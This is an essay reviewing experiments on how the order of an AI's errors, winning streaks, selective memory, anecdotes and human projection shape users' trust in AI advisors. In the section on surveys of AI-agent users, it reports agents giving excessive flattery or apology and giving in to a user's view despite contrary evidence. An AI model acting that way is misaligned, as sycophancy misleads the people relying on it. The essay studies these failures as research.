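Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, compared people who could recognise an AI's errors with people who mostly couldn't. Participants looked at 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods. Each photograph had a name that supposedly came from an image classifier and a highlighted area that supposedly explained the name. The name was right for 19 photographs and wrong for 21. Of the 111 people in the analysis, about half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. In each group, some people saw all the correct names first and others all the wrong ones. All participants judged each name for themselves and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

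Experts who saw the errors first gave lower trust ratings on average than any other group. Their trust rose only slightly when the classifier began getting everything right. Experts who saw the correct names first started with high trust and lost much of it. Nourani and colleagues conclude that a bad first impression lasts, while a good one gives users a chance to adjust.

A user with no bias would also show much of this pattern. If the full-score user started with a prior of 8 hits and 2 misses, her eight estimates would average 77% if the correct names came first and 41% if the errors did, although she would end at 54% in both cases. From the first rating to the last, her estimate would fall by 33 points with the correct names first and rise by about 1 point with the errors first.

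The estimates of the classifier's overall accuracy are better evidence, because participants made them after seeing all 40 photographs. Experts who had seen the correct names first gave higher estimates than those who had seen the errors first, though the true figure was 47.5% for both, which is a primacy effect. Experts who thought the classifier had changed should instead have given more weight to the later photographs. In the errors-first group, 11 of 27 experts said they had distrusted the classifier throughout, and 5 said their trust had fallen even though the classifier was improving. One expert noticed the improvement but still distrusted the classifier because its mistakes "were too scandalous". On a trust questionnaire at the end, however, the difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

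Novices overestimated the classifier's accuracy, and the order of its hits and misses made no significant difference to their trust, perhaps because they couldn't tell the two apart.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, removed that difficulty by giving the correct answer after every image. They asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for threats or social media moderators protecting teenagers. Each person saw 14 images with an AI's classifications. The AI made one error, in which it flagged something harmless, or no error at all. The error came first, last or at a random point, and was either severe or minor, according to ratings from 117 other people. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire once, after the last image. These are the average scores, on a scale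 from 1 to 5:

| Type of error | First | Last | Random | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

A minor error made almost no difference whenever it came. A severe error lowered trust, most of all when it came last, though the gap between a severe error at the start and one at the end was only 0.26. The two groups in the "never" column differed by 0.14 although neither saw an error, which gives some idea of how much these averages vary by chance.

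The effect was concentrated in the military setting, where trust was 0.85 lower after a severe error at the end than after no error, and 0.91 lower than after a minor error at the end. In the social media setting, no difference between groups was significant. Freel and colleagues do not list a significant difference between a severe error first and a severe error last, the comparison that would isolate order. When they excluded people who saw no error, the overall effect of timing was still significant, but barely (p = 0.047). The study therefore gives some evidence of recency after serious errors and none after minor ones.

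The simple version of Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts a much larger effect. Suppose a user's trust starts at 80%, an error removes a fifth of it, and each success closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 100%. The user would finish at 98% if the single error came first and 79% if it came last. That difference is about 0.8 on the questionnaire's scale, three times what participants showed for severe errors.

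A full-score user counts every miss equally, which makes the comparison with participants harder when mistakes differ in severity. The questionnaire covered risk and negative consequences as well as competence, and one wrong military alert can do more harm than many wrong labels on holiday photos. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Severity is a sensible reason for lower trust, but it doesn't explain why the same mistake should reduce trust more when it comes at the end.

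Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied runs of errors instead of single ones. Participants worked with an automated system for recognising CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to keep out bots. Depending on the condition, the system made several errors in a row early, midway or late in the task, or had no such run. Its average reliability was the same in every condition, yet runs of errors reduced overall trust. Trust was significantly lower after a late run than with no run.

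Wang and colleagues attribute this to the peak-end rule. A late run of errors is both the system's worst stretch and its last, so the result fits the rule, but it fits recency equally well. To separate the two, an experimenter could put the worst run in the middle and finish with a long stretch of correct answers. The peak-end rule predicts that the run would still lower trust, whereas recency predicts that its effect would fade. Unlike scattered errors, a run also gives users some reason to think that the system has broken down, so those who see one just before the end may be right to expect another error.

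### When the advisor has time to recover

Other experiments followed people's trust or reliance after the error, and several found early errors more damaging. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, then recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. The researchers suggest that people who have built up trust in a system become more tolerant of an occasional error.

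The full-score user would also react less to a late error. With her usual prior, a miss on the first answer lowers her estimate by 7.3 points, while a miss after twelve hits lowers it by about 4. But she needs four hits to recover from the first miss and ten to recover from the later one. A series of 14 cases leaves little room for ten more hits after a late error, so the participants' rapid recovery suggests they gave the old error less weight than she would.

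*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments in which a forecasting algorithm made a substantial error either when users first started using it or after long use. The early error caused a large and lasting drop in reliance, while the late error caused a smaller, temporary one. When users had more control over how to use the forecasts, the timing of the error no longer had a significant effect.

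In *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022) put 61 drivers through a 35-minute automated drive in a simulator. For some, the car lost the lane markings a minute after setting off and zigzagged across the road, moving up to 1.2 metres sideways. For others, this happened near the end. Drivers rated their trust after each event, and trust stayed lower during the drive among those who experienced the early failure than among those who did not. But the second group had seen no failure for most of the drive, so the groups differed in the evidence they had, not just in its order.

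In *When the AI is wrong*, Mesters found that people rated an AI as more trustworthy if its errors came early than if they came late, the opposite of what Mesters had expected. The 197 participants estimated the percentage of orange pixels in images, received the AI's recommendation and then gave a final estimate. The AI was wrong in 10% of trials. The timing of the errors made no significant difference to how much weight participants gave its advice. Mesters suggests that many participants may not have noticed the errors.

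The largest of these studies, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), found little effect of order. Its two experiments had 713 participants in total, who saw blurred photographs in which a fictitious AI had marked the supposed location of a face with a box. They had six seconds to accept the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people saw the same 40 images, and the AI was right on 60% of them. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. At the end, the groups did not differ significantly in how accurate or trustworthy they thought the AI was. Order had only a small effect on how closely their boxes matched the AI's.

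In the second experiment, participants worked through two sessions and believed that the researchers had updated the AI in between. Again, their ratings didn't differ by order. If they were rating the updated AI, they paid too little attention to order, because a full-score user would have given the second session more weight.

### Why the results conflict

The findings look less contradictory when grouped by what the researchers measured:

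| Study | What users saw | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues | All errors first or last | Experts' final estimate of accuracy | Lower if errors came first |
| Freel and colleagues | One severe error | Final trust | Lowest if the error came last |
| Wang and colleagues | A run of errors | Overall trust | Lower after a late run than after none |
| Mesters | Errors in 10% of trials | Trust and weight of advice | Trust lower after late errors, weight unchanged |
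| Kahr and colleagues | Early or late errors | Trust and reliance over time | Reliance fell only after early errors, then recovered |
| *When Algorithms Err* | One substantial error | Reliance after the error | Larger and longer drop after an early error |
| Pesenti and colleagues | Rising, steady or falling accuracy | Final trust, agreement with the AI | No difference in trust, small effect on agreement |

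Late errors mostly lower trust ratings, while early errors mostly lower reliance. One reason is that the two kinds of study measure different things. Some collect a trust rating at the end of the session, when the advisor has had time to regain the user's trust after an early error but not after an error on its last answer. Others track reliance over time and measure how far it fell after the error, and a user with little experience of the advisor has good reason to react more. The same person could therefore show a larger drop in reliance after an early error and lower final trust after a late one.

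The number of errors matters too. Participants in Freel and colleagues' study saw one error among thirteen correct answers, so those who saw it first had plenty of reason to forgive it. The experts in Nourani and colleagues' study saw 21 errors in a row before the first correct name. By then, many had made up their minds and may have stopped looking closely at later answers.

Severe errors seem more likely than minor ones to produce an order effect, but the effect can go in either direction. Freel and colleagues describe one robot experiment in which a failure at the end of a task damaged trust most, and another in which severe errors at the beginning did.

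Long-term use may weaken first impressions without erasing them. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, combines laboratory experiments, including one with four sessions over two weeks, with interviews of logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Some early experiences anchored people's behaviour and led them to rely on the AI too much or too little for a time. As people became familiar with a system, they grew more tolerant of its errors, which was not always appropriate.

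Nourani and colleagues suggest showing new users both correct and incorrect answers, so that a lucky or unlucky start doesn't shape their view of the system. But this may also make them rely on it less. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked users to examine an AI's performance critically, to help them judge when to rely on it. In their experiment with 234 people, reliance fell instead, possibly because users had seen the AI's weaknesses early.

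### Winning streaks

Most of these experiments varied when an advisor failed. The idea that successes build trust depends more on how people interpret several successes in a row. People who hold the hot-hand belief expect a streak of successes to continue, while people who commit the gambler's fallacy expect it to end. Both expectations are mistaken if each outcome is independent of the last and the chance of success is constant.

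People bought predictions of plainly random events after seeing a few earlier predictions come true, in an experiment by Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015) cited in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025). Such streaks easily arise by chance. If 400 people each receive random predictions of four coin tosses, about 25 will see all four come true. Four correct predictions are 16 times as likely from a perfect predictor as from a guesser. But someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that anyone can predict a fair coin should now raise that to only about 16 in a million, which is still no reason to pay.

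People paid for worthless advice, which is some of the clearest evidence that a few successes can create unearned reliance. But it doesn't show that streaks have a special effect. Someone who wrongly believes that coin tosses are predictable could be counting the hits correctly and responding only to their number. To isolate the effect of a streak, an experimenter has to hold the number of hits constant.

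Herold and colleagues tested 900 participants and analysed the data from 810. Each person saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided after each sequence whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Three groups saw the same sequences but believed they came from different sources. One group believed they were an AI's predictions of whether share prices would rise or fall, and another that they were a person's predictions. The third believed they were dice rolls, where a success meant beating an unknown but fixed number.

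The sequences 10101111 and 11110101, where 1 is a success and 0 a failure, are the reverse of each other, so both have six successes, two failures and one run of four successes. The full-score user with a prior of 8 hits and 2 misses arrives at 14/18, or 78%, after either. A believer in the hot hand would expect more of the first sequence because it ends with the run. The user whose trust moves a fifth of the way toward 100% after each success and toward 0% after each failure would also favor the first, ending at 83% after it and 70% after the second. Someone prone to the gambler's fallacy would prefer the second because she would think the first is due for a failure.

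For AI and human predictions, the position of the streak of successes made almost no difference on average. In a regression, participants were slightly less likely to count on the AI when the streak came at the end, which is the opposite of a hot-hand effect. The AI and human groups didn't differ significantly in this respect. The dice group showed a clear gambler's fallacy. The share of sequences they counted on was about 13 percentage points lower when the streak came at the end.

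The total number of successes mattered much more. To measure its effect, Herold and colleagues paired each sequence with its opposite, swapping successes and failures, so 11110101 was paired with 00001010. They then took how often people counted on sequences with mostly successes and subtracted how often they counted on those with mostly failures. The score would be 1 for someone who always followed the majority and 0 for someone who ignored it.

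| Supposed source | Effect of mostly successes |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.61 |
| AI | 0.56 |
| Dice | 0.30 |

The gap between the human and AI groups was not significant in a direct comparison of participants' scores, but it was significant in a regression that used every individual decision. The dice group differed clearly from the other two in both analyses.

The low score for dice reflects a separate mistake. Because the number to beat stayed the same within a sequence, past results helped predict whether the next roll would succeed. If every number from one to six was equally likely to be the one to beat, six successes in eight rolls imply about a 70% chance that the next roll will succeed, and two successes imply about 30%. Participants should therefore have followed the majority every time. Instead, they paid least attention to the record for dice, the only case where they knew that the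 chance of success was fixed.

These results count against the idea that people trust an AI more because its recent successes came in a row. Participants responded to how often the AI had been right and hardly at all to when it had been right. The experiment could have missed small effects, though, because it recorded only a yes or no. A user whose estimate of the AI's chance of succeeding next moved from 70% to 83% would expect a success both times. Participants also saw each record as a finished list in which all successes looked alike. Someone who experiences a streak over several days, with each answer solving one of their own problems, may react differently.

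A second stage tested whether people stay with a source after doing well with it. The researchers arranged for the most common choices to be mostly right for half the participants and mostly wrong for the other half. Participants in the AI and human groups averaged about 16 correct choices out of 24 in the first condition and 8 in the second. They learned their score and then chose whether an AI or a human would supply one more sequence. Among those who had started with the AI, 65% stayed with it after good results and 47% after bad ones. Among those who had started with the human, 25% stayed after good results and 12% after bad ones. Success therefore appears to have increased reliance on either source, although most people who had started with the human chose the AI whatever their score. Staying with a source after a good score is not necessarily a bias, because participants earned money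 for correct choices and had reason to prefer a source they seemed able to predict.

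## Which successes and failures people remember and retell

Herold and colleagues showed each record as a finished list, so their participants didn't have to remember anything. A chatbot user has no such list, so if a friend asks how often the chatbot is right, she can only go by the answers she happens to remember.

Tversky and Kahneman noted that judging frequency by ease of recall, or availability, generally works because common events tend to be easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event easy to recall. For instance, a user may easily recall a dramatic answer from a chatbot even if it has given only one like it.

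### How selective memory changes the score

Let p be an advisor's true accuracy, h the chance that the user later remembers a hit, and m the chance that she remembers a miss. If she goes only by what she remembers, and makes no allowance for what she has forgotten, her estimate will on average be about

remembered accuracy = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·m)

Suppose an advisor gives 100 answers and gets 70 right. A user who remembers half of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones will recall 35 right and 6 wrong, so the advisor will seem to be right 85% of the time. If she instead remembers a fifth of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, she will recall 14 right and 15 wrong, and the advisor will seem to be right only 48% of the time.

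Only the ratio of h to m matters. Someone who remembers 5% of the hits and 2% of the misses also arrives at 85%. A bad memory alone doesn't make people overtrust an advisor. Someone who forgets nine answers in ten, hits and misses alike, still gets the right figure on average, though it can be off by chance because so few answers are left.

| True accuracy | If she remembers hits 2.5 times as often | If she remembers misses 2.5 times as often |
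|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 29% |
| 70% | 85% | 48% |
| 90% | 96% | 78% |

Better advisors still score higher in both columns, so selective memory distorts users' estimates of each advisor's accuracy more than their ability to rank advisors. But a user who remembers hits more readily than misses sees advisors with accuracies of 70% and 90% as only about ten points apart, and may not think the better one is worth paying for.

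A few vivid failures can cancel the inflated trust that a few vivid successes create. Suppose an AI advisor gives a user 100 answers, of which 70 are hits and 30 are misses. Ten of the hits are brilliant, and she remembers 90% of those and a fifth of everything else. She recalls 21 hits and 6 misses, so she estimates that the advisor is right 78% of the time. If 5 of the misses are disasters that she remembers as well as the brilliant hits, her estimate drops to 69%. When vivid hits and vivid misses are equally memorable, they raise her estimate only if they make up a larger share of the hits than of the misses. Here they make up one in seven hits and one in six misses, so her estimate falls slightly below the true rate of 70%.

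The formula applies to people who consult their memories, not to those who update a running impression after every answer, as Yang and colleagues' participants did. It also assumes that the user knew which answers were right, because she will remember a wrong answer as a hit if she believed it was right.

### Predictions without a date

People may remember hits better than misses partly because some misses never happen at a particular moment. Madey and Gilovich (1993), in *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information*, ran four experiments on what people remember when they expect something to happen. Participants who didn't know when the relevant events were likely to occur remembered events that confirmed their expectation better than events that contradicted it. The difference was smaller among participants who did know. In the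 fourth experiment, participants who didn't know the timing spent longer on the confirming events, so at least part of the imbalance arose while they were taking the events in.

If a chatbot tells someone that her houseplant will recover, a new leaf will remind her of the prediction, but nothing prompts her to count a miss on a day when the plant looks unchanged. If the chatbot says the plant will recover within two weeks, she knows when to check. With code, she sees whether the program runs or crashes as soon as she tries it, so a wrong answer is as easy to notice as a right one. If the finding carries over to AI advisors, users should remember hits more than misses for vague, long-range advice, and about equally for code. However, nobody in these experiments was keeping track of an advisor, so the effect on h and m is a guess.

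In a 2022 paper on memory for predictions, Sklenar, Urban Levy and Leshikar write that earlier evidence, though limited, also suggests that people remember outcomes better when they match what they predicted. If so, users who expect a chatbot to be right would remember its successes better than its failures. The reverse would hold for sceptics, so both groups would find that experience confirmed what they already thought.

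### The best and worst outcomes

*The Influence of Reward Value on Memory and Decision Making* (Madan, 2014) reports two experiments, conducted with Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch, on whether people remember extreme results. Participants clicked on pictures of doors to win or lose points. Some doors always had the same outcome, while each risky door had two equally likely outcomes. After at least 240 choices, participants saw each door again and reported the first outcome that came to mind, then estimated how often the door had led to each outcome.

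The first experiment, with 107 people in the analysis, had one risky door for gains and one for losses. In the second, with 68 people, every outcome was zero or a gain. The counts below are derived from Madan's test statistics and exclude people who named some other number.

| Risky door | Extreme outcome in that experiment | People who named it first | People who named the door's other outcome first |
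|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 0 or +40 | +40 (best) | 60 | 30 |
| Experiment 1: 0 or −40 | −40 (worst) | 73 | 15 |
| Experiment 2: 40 or 80 | 80 (best) | 37 | 24 |
| Experiment 2: 0 or 40 | 0 (worst) | 58 | 4 |

The best and worst outcomes came to mind first in every case, but the worst did so much more reliably. In both experiments, people also overestimated how often the worst outcome had occurred. They overestimated the frequency of the best outcome only in the first experiment, and by less. If people remember an AI's answers the way they remembered the points behind doors, they will remember its worst failures better than its best successes, and their memories will lower their trust more than raise it.

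A door that gave either 0 or 40 points appeared in both experiments. In the first, 40 was the most anyone could win, and twice as many people thought of the 40 as the 0. In the second, where another door gave 80, almost everyone thought of the 0. People remember an outcome because of how it compares with the others around it. A boiler diagnosis that amazes someone who has only asked the chatbot for recipes might not stand out to a heating engineer who consults it all day.

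Nearly half of the participants in the first experiment correctly reported that a door's two outcomes had come up equally often, but most of them still thought of the extreme outcome first. Of those who gave the right frequencies for the losing door, 73% named the loss of 40 first and 9% named 0. These participants also took more risks for gains than for losses, as the others did, which suggests that a user who accurately estimates an advisor's record might still not rely on the advisor accordingly.

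Participants who first thought of the best outcome chose the risky door more often, and those who first thought of the worst chose it less often, even after Madan controlled for the outcomes they had received. He points out that this doesn't prove memory drove the choices. Extreme outcomes may have drawn attention when they occurred and affected memory and choice separately.

Later experiments by the same group suggest that the effect lasts. Guo, Simonsen and colleagues, in *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays*, tested 277 people up to seven days after they had learned the outcomes. But the effect may last without a memory of any particular event. Mason, Madan and colleagues (2022), in *Biased confabulation in risky choice*, found that people were very poor at recalling exact outcomes and made up plausible ones that leaned towards the extremes.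 A user may thus keep a general sense that the chatbot can be amazing, or dangerous, after forgetting the details of the answer that gave her that idea.

Extreme outcomes may also matter more when people encounter them early. The last experiment in *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) had 390 participants. Some of them encountered an extra door that paid either 5 or 95 points, one lower and the other higher than any payoff from the other doors. This changed how they chose between the other doors if it happened early, but had no effect if it happened later.

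People who learn from experience tend to give extreme outcomes too much weight and rare ones too little, and a single brilliant answer is usually both extreme and rare. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* tested the two tendencies together and found that the neglect of rare outcomes was considerably stronger. People still gave rare outcomes too little weight when they were extreme, though the neglect was smaller. This suggests that one spectacular success in a hundred answers would affect most users less than it should. A possible explanation is that people decide from a few remembered cases, which usually won't include the rare one. A minority who do remember it could still give it far too much weight.

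Dwelling on extremes can also be reasonable. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argue that people with little time to decide should consider the most important possible consequences more often than their probability warrants. Someone asking about two medicines has good reason to remember the one time a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but she would be wrong to judge how often this happens by how easily she remembers it.

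### When a striking success is a bad sign

Even an accurately remembered success can mislead people about who is a good forecaster. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly calling an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and data from a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists.

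A correct extreme prediction can be more likely to come from a less accurate forecaster, because reckless forecasters make more extreme predictions. For example, two forecasters might each make 100 predictions. The careful one makes only two extreme predictions, both when the evidence is strong, and gets one right. The reckless one makes 30 and gets three right. Both are right on 80% of their ordinary predictions, so the careful forecaster is right about 79% of the time overall and the reckless one 59%. Yet a correct extreme prediction is three times as likely to come from the reckless forecaster, and two in a row are nine times as likely if the predictions are independent.

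Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, describes Denrell and Fang's study of about 50 economists' forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005. They counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average. Economists with better records on extreme events had worse records in general, and the one with the most accurate extreme forecasts "had, by far, the worst forecasting record". One economist, Sung Won Sohn, raised his forecasts for 2005 after visiting a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He came first in the survey that year, after coming 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two rankings.

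In Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, Denrell says these forecasters are famous because people remember that they were right when no one else was. Keohane gives the example of Nouriel Roubini, who became famous for warning of the 2008 recession. Roubini then predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009, but it ended the year just under $80.

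This seems to conflict with the earlier point that success on a hard question is good evidence of ability, but the advisors there had to answer every hard question, whereas economists choose how far to stray from the consensus. Chatbots can likewise give bold or cautious answers. A chatbot that names a single exact fault whenever someone describes a broken boiler will occasionally look brilliant but will often lead people to buy the wrong part. Listing three likely causes may be more useful, though it will seldom amaze anyone. The user who fixed her boiler with a chatbot's advice can't tell from that one success which kind she has. She would need to know how often its firm diagnoses are wrong.

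### What users of AI agents recall

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) provides rare evidence about what people remember of an AI's failures. The researchers asked 73 experienced users of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as changing a piece of software, to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Each participant then read about five of the 23 kinds of failure the researchers had identified, with an example of each, and reported whether they had ever experienced that kind. Between 14 and 17 people judged each kind.

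Without prompting, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure of one of the 23 kinds the researchers were studying. The others gave vaguer or more general accounts. The specific descriptions covered 14 of the 23 kinds, but when participants read examples, at least one person reported having experienced each kind. How often people mentioned a kind of failure unprompted did not correlate with how many recognised it from an example (rho = −0.06, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship). Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 (81%) had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

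Some of this would happen even if memory were unbiased. Each person described one incident, and 36 incidents picked at random from 23 equally common kinds would cover only about 18 kinds. If people had chosen at random among the kinds of failure they had met, there would be roughly an 8% chance that none of the 36 chose flattery. Participants may also have remembered the flattery but thought it too trivial to report as a failure. The absence of any correlation is harder to explain, but with so few incidents and so few people judging each kind, the study could have missed a moderate one.

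The comparison has a weakness too, because recognising a failure from an example also relies on memory. A participant might have forgotten an incident, or read a plausible story and wrongly concluded that it had happened to her. Mittal and colleagues show that two ways of asking people about the past give unrelated answers, but they can't show which is closer to what the agents did. They also asked only about failures, so their results can't be used to estimate h or the ratio of h to m.

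People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who only thought it plausible, and they were more willing to keep delegating. This is surprising given the experiments in which every miss cut trust sharply. Experienced users may have learned how to deal with failures, as many of their answers about checking and rewording instructions suggest. But the study recruited people who use agents often, so it would have missed anyone who stopped using them after a failure.

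A search in December 2026 found no study that compares users' memories of an AI's successes and failures with a log of its answers, though one may exist. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) was the closest study found. In it, 184 people came up with ideas for solving problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and wrote a sentence about each idea, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they tried to identify which ideas and sentences were their own, and the researchers checked their answers against the record. When the chatbot had helped with the idea but the participant had written the sentence alone, the odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than when the participant had done both alone. Participants also overestimated how well they had done on this memory test.

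That experiment had no right or wrong answers, but it shows another way users can lose track of how well a chatbot has performed. A user who misremembers the chatbot's idea as her own won't credit the chatbot if the idea was good or blame it if the idea was wrong.

A company with chat logs could measure h and m directly. It could ask consenting users, a week later, to list the answers they remember, and have experts grade every answer in the log. If users' trust matched the accuracy of the remembered answers more closely than the accuracy of the whole log, that would be good evidence that selective memory shapes trust.

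### From memory to anecdote

Many people hear about an AI's successes and failures before they experience any themselves. The memory formula also applies to these reports, with h and m as the chances that someone passes on a hit or a miss. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and gets 75% right. If users post about one in every 10,000 hits and one in every 1,000 misses, readers will see 75 hits and 250 misses. Anyone who takes the posts for a fair sample will conclude that the chatbot is right 23% of the time.

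Mittal and colleagues also examined 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of failures. How often each kind of failure appeared in the posts was almost unrelated to how many study participants had experienced it (rho = 0.03). Of the 17 people asked, 15 had seen an agent give in to a user's view despite contrary evidence, but this made up only 1.4% of the failures in the posts. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was about agents that kept running without making progress, which 11 of the 17 had experienced. The researchers acknowledge that people may post mainly about unusual, frustrating or costly failures, and they left out success stories, so the posts can't be used to tell whether successes or failures spread more.

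Telling a story also changes the teller's memory. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* (2000) observes that people talk about events to amuse or convince their listeners. In its experiments, people who wrote a slanted account later remembered the events with a slant, even when the account contained few details. After telling friends about her boiler three times, the user may remember the chatbot's diagnosis as quicker and more certain than it was.

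As a story spreads, people often leave out how reliable it is. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025), people listened to economic forecasts and passed them on in voice messages. According to an abstract of the study, information about a forecast's reliability was lost more than twice as much as the forecast itself. People who heard the retold versions gave reliable and unreliable claims similar weight. An earlier version, *Lost in Transmission* (2024), reports that speakers forgot the reliability information rather than omitting it on purpose, and that reminders could prevent the loss. If the same process applies to stories about AI advisors, "It found the fault in my boiler" would spread further than "but it got my tax wrong twice".

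Statistics fade faster than stories even for the person who first heard them. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) compared accounts of single cases with figures that summarised many. The statistics changed people's beliefs more at first, but after a day their effect had shrunk by 73%, while the effect of the stories had shrunk by 32%. In a column about the study for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the researchers put the remaining effects at about 5 percentage points for statistics and 12 for stories. They also found that people could recall the stories more easily.

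*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally involved, for example because the threat was severe, the subject was health or the outcome affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the stakes felt lower or the issue concerned other people. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025), a later meta-analysis of messages about the environment, found that stories increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while statistics affected their attitudes only under some conditions.

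These papers were about persuasion in general, not trust in AI. If the pattern holds for trust in AI, an accuracy figure should compare well with anecdotes in persuading someone who is choosing a chatbot to summarise meetings. It should compare worst when a user wants to know whether she can take two medicines together. A friend's story about a chatbot that spotted or missed a dangerous combination of drugs would probably sway her more than the figure would.

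## Inferring general ability from one impressive success

A user has seen her chatbot diagnose a fault in her boiler but has never seen it answer a question about medicines. The diagnosis should affect how much she trusts it on medicines only if skill at one predicts skill at the other. People who can answer hard questions can usually answer easy ones too. This link can be much weaker in AI systems, so a user who judges a chatbot as she would judge a person may overestimate its general ability after one success.

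### When one success should count for a lot

In 1987 the psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston reported that people judging someone's ability treat a success as more informative than a failure. This is reasonable when even capable people usually fail. The racing tipster's one correct tip, for example, should outweigh five wrong ones.

Suppose an advisor is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong advisor answers 60% of hard questions and 98% of easy ones correctly, while a weak advisor answers 5% of hard questions and 80% of easy ones correctly. Before seeing any answers, a user should expect 89% accuracy on easy questions. A correct answer to a hard question is twelve times as likely from a strong advisor, so seeing one raises the probability that the advisor is strong from 50% to 92%. The user's expected accuracy on easy questions then rises to 0.92 × 98% + 0.08 × 80%, or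 about 97%. The table shows what the user should believe after each kind of answer.

| One answer seen | Chance the advisor is strong | Expected accuracy, easy questions | Expected accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 89% | 33% |
| Hard success | 92% | 97% | 56% |
| Hard failure | 30% | 85% | 21% |
| Easy success | 55% | 90% | 35% |
| Easy failure | 9% | 82% | 10% |

Skowronski and Carlston's finding fits the hard questions in the table. On easy questions, a failure changes her expectations more than a success does. Misses had the same effect in the earlier experiments, where the advisors were usually right.

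The 97% figure assumes that a single ability determines how well the advisor answers both hard and easy questions. If its skills on hard and easy questions are unrelated, a hard success should still raise her expectation for hard questions to 56%, but her expectation for easy questions should stay at 89%. If she thinks a single ability and unrelated skills are equally likely, she should expect about 93% on easy questions. The hard success doesn't help her tell which is true, because it was equally likely either way. She would need to see answers to both kinds of question. For example, a hard success together with an easy failure is about three times as likely if the skills are unrelated.

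### Do people expect AI to struggle where humans do?

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term "human projection" for the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right and failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard people found a question barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

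The researchers then paid 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly. Another 222 made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person. Estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest questions to 65% on the hardest, and estimates for a person fell from about 85% to 30%. People assumed that questions harder for humans would also be harder for ChatGPT, but their estimates for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply. Their average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, close to its actual score of 82%, but they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

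In the next stage, participants estimated ChatGPT's chances on one of ten very hard questions, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and then estimated again. In the researchers' regressions, a success on a hard question raised the estimate about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy question lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. For participants judging a human, these differences were about 16 and 11 points.

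The first result doesn't settle whether people infer a general ability. Participants always estimated ChatGPT's chances on a hard question, so those who had seen it solve a hard question may simply have reasoned from one hard question to another like it, as Dreyfuss and Raux themselves point out. Resemblance doesn't explain the failures, though. If people had relied on it, seeing ChatGPT fail a hard question should have lowered their estimates more than seeing it fail an easy one, but it lowered them less. The failures therefore support the idea that people infer a general ability. This stage also didn't test the step from 89% to 97% in the example above, because nobody estimated ChatGPT's chances on an easy question after seeing it solve a hard one.

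Projection isn't necessarily irrational. Most users know little about how an AI works, and Dreyfuss and Raux point out that human performance is a natural starting point for them. A user who ignored difficulty and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the error but might take much longer to find out what the AI can do. People also seem to project more than difficulty onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicting an AI's choices relied on their own choices about as much as people predicting other humans' choices did, but their predictions were less accurate.

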